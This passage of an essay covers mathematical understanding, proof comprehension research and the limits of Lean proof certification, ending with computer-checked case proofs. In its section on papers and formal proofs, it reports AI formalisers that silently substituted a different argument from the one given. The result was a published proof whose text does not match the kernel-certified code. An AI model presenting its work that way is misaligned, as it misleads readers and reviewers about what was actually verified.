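Hamami and Morris, in *Understanding in Mathematics* (2024), offer a more unified account. They say that a person understands a proof if and only if she has rationally reconstructed the plan behind it. They take their idea of a plan from the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom planning means turning a general intention, such as building a house, into more specific ones, such as digging the foundations. In a proof, every intention is either to show something, which needs further planning, or to infer something in a single step. The plan is a tree with the theorem at the top. For √2 it looks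 roughly like this:

```
Show that no fraction in lowest terms equals √2
    Show that if √2 = a/b, then a and b are both even
        Show that a is even
            Infer that a² = 2b²
            Infer that a is even
        Show that b is even
            Infer that b² = 2c², where a = 2c
            Infer that b is even
    Infer that a/b is not in lowest terms
```

The reader has to recover the tree and reproduce the reasoning behind each branch, so that she can see why someone who wanted to prove the line above would choose to prove the lines below it. Understanding then comes in degrees, depending on how much of the tree she has reconstructed, and we can say exactly which part she is missing. Checking a proof requires neither, and it goes in a different order. In the proof about √2, a checker reaches the contradiction last, while someone planning the proof thinks of it near the start.

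Hamami and Morris test the account on James McKay's very short 1959 proof of a theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy about groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse that undoes each element. The rule must also give the same result however one brackets three elements. The theorem is that if a prime p divides the number of elements in a finite group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. Here xᵖ means p copies of x combined, and 1 is the identity.

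Suppose p = 3 and a group has n elements, where 3 divides n. There are n² triples (x, y, z) that combine to give the identity e, because x and y can be anything and together they fix z. If (x, y, z) is one of these triples, then so are (y, z, x) and (z, x, y), so triples whose entries are not all equal come in threes. Since n² is a multiple of 3, so is the number of remaining triples. These have the form (x, x, x), and there is one for each solution of x³ = e.

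It is easy to check all this and still wonder why anyone would think of listing triples. Hamami and Morris say that a reader in this position has failed to reproduce the first decision in the plan, and they find the remedy in McKay's own introduction, which starts with p = 2 and the group's table. A clock with only four hours will do as an illustration. The rule is addition, 4 counts as 0, and 0 is the identity:

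| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row contains one 0. Off the diagonal from top left to bottom right, the zeros come in pairs, such as 1 + 3 and 3 + 1. With an even number of rows, this leaves an even number of zeros on the diagonal, where an element combines with itself. Here there are two, from 0 + 0 and 2 + 2. For p = 3, it is natural to try triples instead of pairs. The example is good evidence that readers can check a proof and miss its plan, and that a hint about the plan helps, but it does not show that the plan is all there is to understand.

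Some proofs never had a plan, because someone found them by luck or a machine produced them without planning. Hamami and Morris say that a reader can proceed as if a rational planner had written the proof. They apply this approach to a short proof by induction written by the language model NaturalProver, and it works there because the proof resembles one a person would write. They admit that in such cases the reader is constructing a plan rather than reconstructing one. A very long formal proof may not have a plan that a person could understand.

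The proof by sixteen divisions by 37 raises a different difficulty. Its plan is to list the numbers and divide each one, and any reader can reproduce that decision. On this account the reader understands the proof completely, but still has no idea why 37 divides every number on the list. Hamami and Morris could reasonably accept this, since understanding a proof is different from understanding why its theorem is true, and this proof has no further ideas to grasp, but they would also have to accept that fully understanding a proof can be worth very little.

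Hamami and Morris regard their account as compatible with Avigad's, because they describe how a reader comes to understand a proof and he describes what the reader can do afterwards. They attribute five of his eleven abilities, including outlining the proof and locating where it uses a hypothesis, to knowing the plan. They attribute two others, including offering generalisations, to verification, and the remaining four to general mathematical skill. Counting generalisation as verification is odd, because a kernel can verify the proof about √2 but cannot generate the idea of replacing 2 with 6.

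### Tests of comprehension

Education researchers have had to decide what to ask students. Mejia-Ramos, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, extended an earlier model of how pupils read proofs in school geometry. Their version has seven dimensions. Applied to the proof about √2, they would give questions like these:

| Dimension | Question about √2 |
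|---|---|
| Meaning of terms and statements | What does "lowest terms" mean? |
| Justification of claims | Why must a be even if a² is even? |
| Logical structure | Which earlier line does step 6 contradict? |
| Higher-level ideas | What is the argument, in one sentence? |
| General method | Would the same method work for √3, and for √4? |
| Application to examples | How does the proof rule out 10/7? |
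| Modular structure | Why does the proof need to show that b is even? |

The answer to the question about 10/7 is that 10 is even, so by steps 4 and 5 the 7 would have to be even too. The first three dimensions are about particular lines and how they connect, and the other four are about the proof as a whole. The mathematicians whom the researchers consulted mentioned two other kinds of understanding, recognising where a proof stops being routine and recognising why the obvious approach fails. Both seem closer to the planning that Hamami and Morris describe than to anything in the table.

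Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (2014), used the model in three experiments to find out whether students read proofs badly because they cannot follow them or because they do not read carefully enough. In earlier eye-tracking work, Inglis and Alcock had found that undergraduates looked more at the algebra than mathematicians did, and moved between lines less often.

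In the first experiment, 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University worked individually. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to spend about 20 minutes on training slides, with instructions to identify the key idea in each line of a proof and explain the line using earlier lines or things they already knew. The other half spent slightly less time reading about the history of right-angled triangles. Everyone then studied the same proof, went through it again line by line while commenting aloud, and took a 14-question test with the proof still in front of them.

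The proof shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Suppose there were only finitely many. Multiply all of them except 3 together, then multiply by 4 and add 3. If the list were 3, 7 and 11, the result would be 4 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 311. No prime on the list divides this number, so all its prime factors would leave remainder 1 on division by 4. But a product of such numbers also leaves remainder 1, and 311 leaves remainder 3. One suggested test of understanding in the 2012 model is to give students a bad choice of number and ask why the proof would then fail. For example, if 3 stays in the product, the result is 4 × 3 × 7 × 11 + 3 = 927, which is divisible by 3, a prime on the list.

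The trained students scored higher by 0.95 of a standard deviation. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen trained student would outscore a randomly chosen untrained one about three times in four. The trained students also gave an average of 11.5 real explanations while reading, compared with 5.8 in the other group. In the second experiment, eye-tracking showed that the training increased students' concentration and made them move their attention around the proof more. In the third, students spent 15 minutes of an ordinary lecture on a training booklet, and the benefit remained when the researchers tested them again 20 days later.

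So careless reading probably explains much of what looked like inability. But these were short proofs for undergraduates. The results may not carry over to research papers, because a reader who tries to explain each line may not have the knowledge to do it.

Attempts to improve the text of proofs have been less successful than attempts to change how students read them. Hodds and colleagues describe a study of e-Proofs, computer presentations that added arrows, highlighting and a recorded commentary to a written proof. Students who used them remembered less than students who read the plain text for the same length of time. The researchers suspected that the commentary explained things students needed to work out for themselves, which is a reason for caution about expositions written by AI.

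#### The feeling of understanding

A critic could say that both accounts leave out what understanding feels like. Avigad himself says that the proof with complex numbers typically produces an "aha moment", and that even experts get a warm feeling from it. Perhaps the understanding is this moment, and the abilities only follow from it.

If so, people who feel that they understand ought to do well on tests. In the first Loughborough experiment, the trained students made significantly fewer comments such as "I understand this" than the others, yet scored higher. But they also made fewer comments such as "I don't understand this", so they may have been too busy explaining to report how they felt. Hodds and colleagues also cite a study by Ainsworth and Burcham in which students read a biology text, and those who made more comments like "I understand" did better. The feeling is therefore sometimes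 a useful sign, but its link to test scores varies too much between settings for it to replace a test.

#### One ability or several

Although the test had two questions on each of the seven dimensions, Hodds and colleagues found that a single factor fitted the scores. Students who did well on one dimension tended to do well on the rest. Davies (2020), in *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, asked students to summarise a proof and had judges compare the summaries in pairs. He too argues that comprehension has a single dimension in early undergraduate mathematics.

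Following the steps of a proof and seeing its plan are different things, even if students who do well at one tend to do well at the other. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested structured proofs, which present the main ideas first and the details afterwards. Readers of these proofs were better at choosing a good summary and somewhat worse at justifying steps and applying the method elsewhere, though mostly not by a significant margin. If the pattern is real, a change in presentation can improve one kind of understanding while weakening another. The gap between the two may also be wider among researchers than among first-year students, since a specialist often knows the strategy of a long proof without having checked its details.

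### Who has to understand

Some proofs are too long for most readers to understand as a whole. The standard example is the classification of finite simple groups. A simple group cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number cannot be factored into smaller numbers, and every finite group is built from simple ones. The classification says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Its proof takes up more than 10,000 journal pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people have ever understood all of it.

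Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work on classifying the finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the classification was complete, but one large case, the "quasithin" groups, still depended on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. In the meantime, other mathematicians had used the classification to prove further theorems.

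No single person needed to understand all of this for the work to go on. Understanding is distributed when different people understand different parts and can justify them to each other. Avigad allows for this, since he counts communities among the things that can have abilities. He also mentions how understanding spreads across a group of researchers, citing a study of the classification by Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell. Distributed understanding fits the plan account too, since a few people know the top of the tree and specialists know the branches.

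Mathematicians can share the work of classifying the finite simple groups because they divide long proofs into theorems that others can use without reading the arguments for them. Someone working on one family of groups needs to know exactly what a colleague's theorem says, but not why it is true. When one part of the classification depends on another, mathematicians therefore rely on a referee or a trusted colleague to have certified the theorem.

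With understanding divided this way, a community can still answer a challenge to almost any step by finding the right specialist. It has much more trouble noticing that two distant parts use the same argument, or shortening the whole proof, because that takes someone who knows both parts. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began a shorter and more unified proof, and its volumes have been appearing since 1994. Distributed understanding also lasts only as long as the specialists do, unless they teach their parts to somebody else. Part of a proof can also stay missing for twenty years, as the quasithin case did.

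Long before AI provers existed, mathematicians were therefore relying on theorems that no one person fully understood. The classification still differs from a proof that a machine writes alone, because each published part had at least one author who understood it. The machine's proof is better certified, however, since a kernel would have rejected any formal version of the classification until somebody supplied the missing case.

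## What a certificate guarantees, and the case for wanting one

If a kernel is sound, its acceptance of a proof guarantees only that a particular formal statement follows from particular axioms, which is less than the word "verified" suggests.

Lean users can print the list of axioms that a theorem depends on. The theorems in *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which proposes an approach to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow, depend on three. Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Choice picks an element from any collection that is not empty. Quotient soundness makes equivalent things equal once they are grouped into classes. These are Lean's usual axioms, and few mathematicians object to them, although proving them consistent requires assuming something beyond them.

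A theorem's hypotheses usually deserve more attention than its axioms. Every implication in *The Positive Defect Problem* is a theorem in Lean, but its library "contains no Navier-Stokes object". The certified theorems are about sequences and functions of time, and are connected to the fluid only through their hypotheses. Some of these hypotheses come from the literature, and another is what the proposed search would have to find. The kernel has certified that the conclusion follows if all of them hold.

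A certificate also does not establish whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant, whether an accompanying paper contains the same argument, or whether the theorem is important.

### Proving the wrong statement

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem carelessly gives a simple example of a wrong formal statement. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that the theorem is about natural numbers, which usually start at 1 but start at 0 in Lean. If someone enters the theorem without excluding zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ refutes the formal statement. Lean's kernel would correctly certify this refutation, because the statement as entered is false.

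Anyone who heard that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem would look for a mistake of this kind. A wrong statement is more dangerous when it gives the answer people expect, because then nobody has a reason to check it.

Definitions can go wrong too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives essentially this example. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). The theorem states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution, so r does not exist either. But Lean's function for finding the least member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the theorem.

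Bastounis and his co-authors also prove that no program can decide, for every definition of this type, whether the number it describes exists. This holds even for a program that could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given computer program ever stops. The result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it is about the worst cases, which people presumably cannot decide either. It does not show how often definitions in ordinary papers cause trouble.

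Better evidence of trouble comes from practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who inspected the result. Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. These remarks come from an online discussion, not a systematic audit. However, besides relying on the kernel, Meta had used AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful, and those systems missed errors that readers soon noticed.

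So a person has to read the formal statement, which can be hard. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but a statement about fluids depends on definitions of smoothness, energy and much else, each built on further definitions in Mathlib. Klowden and Tao mention that somebody could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a key definition in Mathlib. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, argues that recognising whether a formal statement means what people intend takes human judgment, which no certificate can contain.

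A formal statement can even match the official wording of a problem without answering the question people cared about. The Clay Mathematics Institute's description of its Navier-Stokes prize problem includes four statements, labelled A to D. OpenAI's proof of September 2026 settles C and D, in which an outside force may act on the fluid. The versions without a force remain open. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The Lean code cannot show whether this was the right problem to solve.

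### When the paper and the formal proof differ

Even if the formal statement is exactly right, a paper published with the formal proof may contain a different argument, possibly a wrong one. Bastounis and colleagues show how easily this happens with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. At x = 0 that product is −1, but the original expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the kernel certified the theorem even though the original proof was still wrong.

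An AI system that formalises a proof typically keeps revising its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the statement, but does not compare the code with the original reasoning. If the original proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced both a written proof and a Lean formalisation, which GPT-6 Astra had produced and verified in 17 hours. When Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two, they found places where they do not match. One is Lemma 8.6, which concerns a function F that repeats in two directions. An operation N takes the rate of change of a function along a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes N. The lemma limits the derivatives of N⁻¹F in terms of the derivatives of F. If ‖G‖ₘ stands for the largest value reached by G or any of its derivatives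 up to order m, the two versions are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K depend on m but not on F. The Lean bound is weaker, because anyone using it needs to control one more derivative of F.

The extra derivative comes from a difference in the proofs. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |k|, and controlling each extra derivative of F cancels one such factor. The paper uses four extra derivatives, which leaves a sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. The Lean proof uses five, which leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻⁴. In two dimensions, a sum of terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻ᵖ is finite whenever p > 2, so the paper's bound is plausible, but the kernel has not checked it.

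The other detailed example is a bound on a term involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different method. The paper cites a standard theorem, while the Lean proof needs only an easier case of it. A human author can cite a textbook, but a formal proof has to include or import a proof of everything it uses, so whoever writes one has an obvious incentive to find a different argument.

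The study does not claim that the paper is wrong. Small departures like these would be unsurprising in a careful human formalisation, and two mismatched bounds do not show that the two proofs differ throughout. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team took two weeks of detailed checking to notice the discrepancy and that OpenAI confirmed it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

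The mismatch still matters to anyone who wants to understand the result. They will read the paper, which specialists already find very hard to follow, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). But the kernel certified the Lean code, which hardly anyone will read. Someone could translate the code back into ordinary prose, but Bastounis and his co-authors point out that somebody would then have to check the translation.

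### Why certification is worth having

Within these limits, a kernel's guarantee is stronger than any a referee can give. Vladimir Voevodsky, who wanted such a guarantee for his own work, explained why in a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. He had lectured there in 1999 and 2000 on one of his early papers, while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong and that he could not save it as stated. Mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work without noticing the error. A weaker lemma turned out to be enough.

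Another mistake lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem connecting algebra with the shapes of spaces. Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that it could not be true, but could not say where the proof failed. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. He concluded that people rarely check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know are correct. He began using a proof assistant called Coq and spent much of the rest of his career on foundations for mathematics suited to it.

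Thurston trusted people to sense where an argument is weak, but in this case the people who knew the argument best dismissed a sound objection. Mistaken ideas can feel exactly like understanding. They may even pass many tests of understanding, since the author of a wrong proof can usually outline it, explain its key steps and suggest how to extend it. Whether a kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on how natural the ideas seem or who had them. The lemma also partly supports Thurston's view, though, because a careful human reading exposed the mistake and the main results survived, much as he would have expected.

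Certification also protects later work, which was Jaffe and Quinn's main reason for insisting on rigour. If a theorem depends on 50 earlier results, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. The real position is better than this suggests, because mathematicians can repair many errors, as Voevodsky did, though only after someone finds them.

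Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three and revised fourteen others a day later. It withdrew the three because a wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two derivative papers used. Not all of the 722 had a Lean formalisation, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first. Formalising the faulty argument as written would have exposed the sign error before anything else depended on it.

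AI-written mathematics makes certification more important for another reason. Klowden and Tao say that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", an impression they form before checking the steps. This has worked fairly well because people with poor mathematical judgment tend to write proofs with visible warning signs. Language models learn to produce text that resembles good proofs, so a polished argument can contain a fundamental mistake. Papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees check line by line only when a result is important enough. If smell no longer separates good proofs from bad ones, mathematicians need another way to decide which proofs deserve their time.

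### When checking leads to understanding

Certification and understanding can also help each other. In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged Lean users to formalise a theorem that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem was the technical basis of a new way to study infinite-dimensional spaces by algebra, and he thought it might be his most important. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof, doubted that anyone else had checked the details and was not quite sure of it himself. Johan Commelin led the team that took up the challenge, which became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment. By June 2021 they had checked the part that worried Scholze, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem.

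The proof was correct apart from small slips. In one, Scholze had overlooked a point about an infimum, the greatest lower bound of a set of numbers, which need not belong to the set. For example, the infimum of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is 0, which is not one of them. He thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed the slip too.

Scholze had asked for his proof to be checked, but he also reported learning what made it work. The proof turns a problem about real numbers into one about certain series with whole-number coefficients, and he had not understood why it needed this detour. To formalise the proof, the team had to prove a lemma from convex geometry, the study of shapes without dents or holes. This made Scholze realise that the detour replaces a non-convex problem with a convex one. Commelin also found a simpler construction to replace a complicated one in the original.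 Scholze said that the argument has too many parts to hold in mind at once, and that Lean helped by showing exactly what remained to be proved at each point.

These gains came from people doing the formalisation by hand for a year and a half. The kernel's verdict removed Scholze's doubts, but he did not learn about convexity from it. A model that formalises a proof in 17 hours can give the same guarantee, but without anyone having spent months working through the argument.

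The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a much older case in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a classroom dialogue with the real history in its footnotes. Its subject is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then V − E + F = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face, stretches the rest flat, cuts every face into triangles and then takes the triangles away one at a time. For a cube it goes like this:

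| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face removed, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| A diagonal drawn across each face | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| All but one triangle removed | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. If one removes the triangles in a suitable order, each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total still does not change. The last triangle gives 1, so the complete solid must give 2. The argument seems to work for any polyhedron.

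But the formula fails for a square picture frame with a bevelled front and back. The frame has 16 vertices, four at each corner. It has 32 edges, four around each corner joint and four along each side, and 16 faces, four on each side. The formula gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof shows why. It requires the solid to stretch flat once a face is removed, and the frame cannot, because it still has a hole through it. The formula also fails for a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top face, where it gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This solid does stretch flat, but the top of the larger cube is now a ring, and a line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge does not cut it in two, so the proof fails at the stage where it draws diagonals.

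Without the proof, people could only have kept a list of exceptions. By finding the step at which each exception fails, they learned which conditions the theorem had left out. Someone formalising Cauchy's argument would get stuck at the same steps, because the kernel would not accept the stretching step for every polyhedron. A person, or perhaps an AI system, would still have to work out which condition to add.

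### Is a correct proof valuable in itself?

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is not enough to make a proof valuable. They call a proof formally correct if somebody could translate it into a formal system. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematicians' inquiries, and they think the main goal of those inquiries is to understand mathematical structures. From this they derive two requirements, neither of which a formally correct proof has to meet: the theorem must interest people working in some area of mathematics, and the proof must contribute to their understanding.

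The requirement that a result be interesting is easy to accept. A computer can certify that 317 × 456 = 144,552 and print a million similar theorems without advancing mathematics. Many people who think informal proofs depend on formal ones would agree, as Weatherall and Wolfson acknowledge.

The requirement of understanding is harder to defend. They write that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing, but they grant that merely knowing whether a theorem is true can be valuable, because people can use it to prove other things. A lemma whose certified proof is unreadable still contributes to understanding if somebody uses it in a proof that everyone understands. They could reply that the value belongs to the theorem and not to its proof, but without the unreadable proof nobody would have the theorem. Their argument shows that certification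 leaves out much of what mathematicians want, but not that a certified proof is worthless until someone understands it.

Weatherall and Wolfson's conclusion also depends heavily on how they define epistemic value. Someone who thinks the special job of a proof is to justify belief in its theorem can agree that mathematicians want other things too. Weatherall and Wolfson anticipate this objection and reply that formal proofs do not justify mathematicians' beliefs anyway. In their view, justification comes from looking for counterexamples, trying known techniques and drawing connections with other results, and formal logic is a mathematical model of that process, as a theory of gravity is a model of the planets. If mathematicians accepted a proof that no existing system could express, they would expect logicians to build a new system.

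They support this by claiming that mathematicians almost never settle a disagreement by formalising the disputed proof. Klowden and Tao's account of a 2011 dispute fits the claim. Edward Nelson announced that the standard axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent, then withdrew the announcement after somebody pointed out a subtle flaw, without anyone needing to formalise anything. But Thomas Hales did formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, after referees reported that they could not certify all of it, and formalisation settled Scholze's private doubts. Formalisation may also be rare because it takes so much work. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising a proof takes five to ten times as much work as writing it, and mathematicians may do it more often if AI systems make it much easier.

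Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that correctness is not necessary for epistemic value, because some mistakes have been more fruitful than most correct proofs. Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology with a paper full of errors. One was his claim that a three-dimensional space must be a sphere if certain algebraic measurements of its holes match those of a sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the Poincaré conjecture. Gottlob Frege tried to derive mathematics from logic, using axioms that turned out to be contradictory, and the failure started decades of work on foundations. Weatherall and Wolfson concede that a wrong proof justifies nothing by itself, and that mathematicians ultimately need correct ones.

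In both examples, the mistake became fruitful after somebody had found it. Poincaré found his own, and Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction. By contrast, nobody located the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof for fifteen years after Simpson's objection, and by Voevodsky's account other mathematicians avoided using the theorem.

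## Theorems certified before anyone understood them

Voevodsky and Kapranov thought they understood a proof that was wrong. By late 2026 mathematicians had the reverse problem of proofs that nearly everyone accepted as correct but nobody could explain. Over the previous year and a half, interviewers had asked several mathematicians how they would feel if an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean and no human could understand the proof. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers, all of which predate the real proof. For Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) of Lean that nobody can read would not count as a proof. De Moura, Lean's developer, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, as long as people checked the formal statement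 and ran several kernels.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said people might not understand such a proof because it is badly explained or because it is so complex that nobody could get through it in a lifetime. If it were only badly explained, he would expect many mathematicians to work on it, with help from AI. If it were too complex, the proof would make him more confident of something he already believed, but his life as a mathematician would hardly change.

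Older computer proofs have clear ideas but details far too long for anyone to read, so they do not fit neatly into either category.

### Proofs that check cases

#### The four-colour theorem

The proof of the four-colour theorem starts with the smallest map that would need five colours if the theorem were false. We can assume that exactly three countries meet at every corner. Let V, E and F be the numbers of corners, borders and countries, counting the surrounding sea as a country. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3V = 2E. Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 then gives 2E = 6F − 12. Since each border belongs to two countries, countries have fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one has five or fewer.

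Alfred Kempe used this fact in 1879. Suppose the smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with three neighbours. Merging that country into one of its neighbours gives a smaller map, which can be coloured with four colours. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it, so the original map did not need five colours, a contradiction.

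The four neighbours might have all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in that order around the country. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it makes red available. If it does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour makes green available. For five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that they can interfere with each other.

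Appel and Haken completed the argument in 1976. In place of the country with five neighbours, they used a list of nearly two thousand groups of countries, called configurations. Every map must contain at least one configuration from the list, but the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain any of them. They proved the first claim largely by hand and the second by computer. For each configuration, the computer had to check every colouring of the ring of countries around it, and a ring of 14 countries has 199,291 colourings that differ by more than a renaming of the colours. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls that Haken told the 1978 mathematics congress in Helsinki that the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

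Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem in the 1990s and soon gave up. As far as they knew, nobody had fully verified even the part meant for human readers. They wrote their own proof and published it in 1997. It follows the same plan with 633 configurations, and it uses 32 rules to show that the list is complete, where Appel and Haken had used more than 300. Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, finished a formal proof in Coq in 2005, with help from Benjamin Werner. It has about 60,000 lines and covers the computer programs as well as the mathematics. Gonthier found that the work also produced some new mathematics, including a way to describe flat maps without any geometry.

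These improvements removed any reasonable doubt about the theorem, but all the proofs still require checking hundreds of configurations. According to HeadTopics, Terence Tao said in his interview that nobody has found a conceptually clear proof, so half a century of work has not produced one. People understand the plan, and each case is a routine extension of what Kempe did with four neighbours. But nothing in the plan guarantees that a suitable list of configurations exists, and the only known way to find out is to produce one and check it.

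#### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. It reduces the problem to several thousand possible arrangements of spheres around a central one and uses a computer to show that none of them improves on Kepler's. They submitted about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

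The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years they reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, explained that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, which he and a large team completed in August 2014.

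The formal proof certified what the referees could not, but it did not reduce the number of cases or make them more enlightening. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem for spheres in eight dimensions in 23 pages, without a large search through cases. Her method does not solve the three-dimensional problem, but before she found it nobody could have been sure that eight dimensions would be easier.

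#### Pythagorean triples

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as in 3² + 4² = 5². In the 1980s, the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could decide whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved in 2016 that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

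A smaller problem of the same kind shows how the proof works. The numbers 1 to 5 cannot each be coloured red or blue without some x, y and x + y all having the same colour, where x and y may be equal. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4. Since 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5, both 3 and 5 must be blue. But then 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, and 2 + 3 = 5. If 1 is blue, the same argument applies with the colours exchanged.

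For Pythagorean triples, the researchers divided the problem into about a million parts, and a computer with 800 processors worked through them in about two days. In each part, the solver tried colours and followed the consequences until it reached a contradiction. An independent program checked the resulting proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes, although a 68-gigabyte file is enough to reconstruct it. A person reading 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read 200 terabytes of text.

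This proof is certainly too long to read in a lifetime, as in Litt's second category, but "too complex" doesn't quite describe it, because no single step is harder than the example with five numbers. It is more like the sixteen divisions on the keypad, on an enormous scale. Someone who read all of it would still not know what is special about 7,825, and perhaps nothing is. Litt's second category should also include proofs with too many interacting ideas for one person to absorb, but nobody has yet produced a clear example.

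### Does an unsurveyable proof make mathematics empirical?

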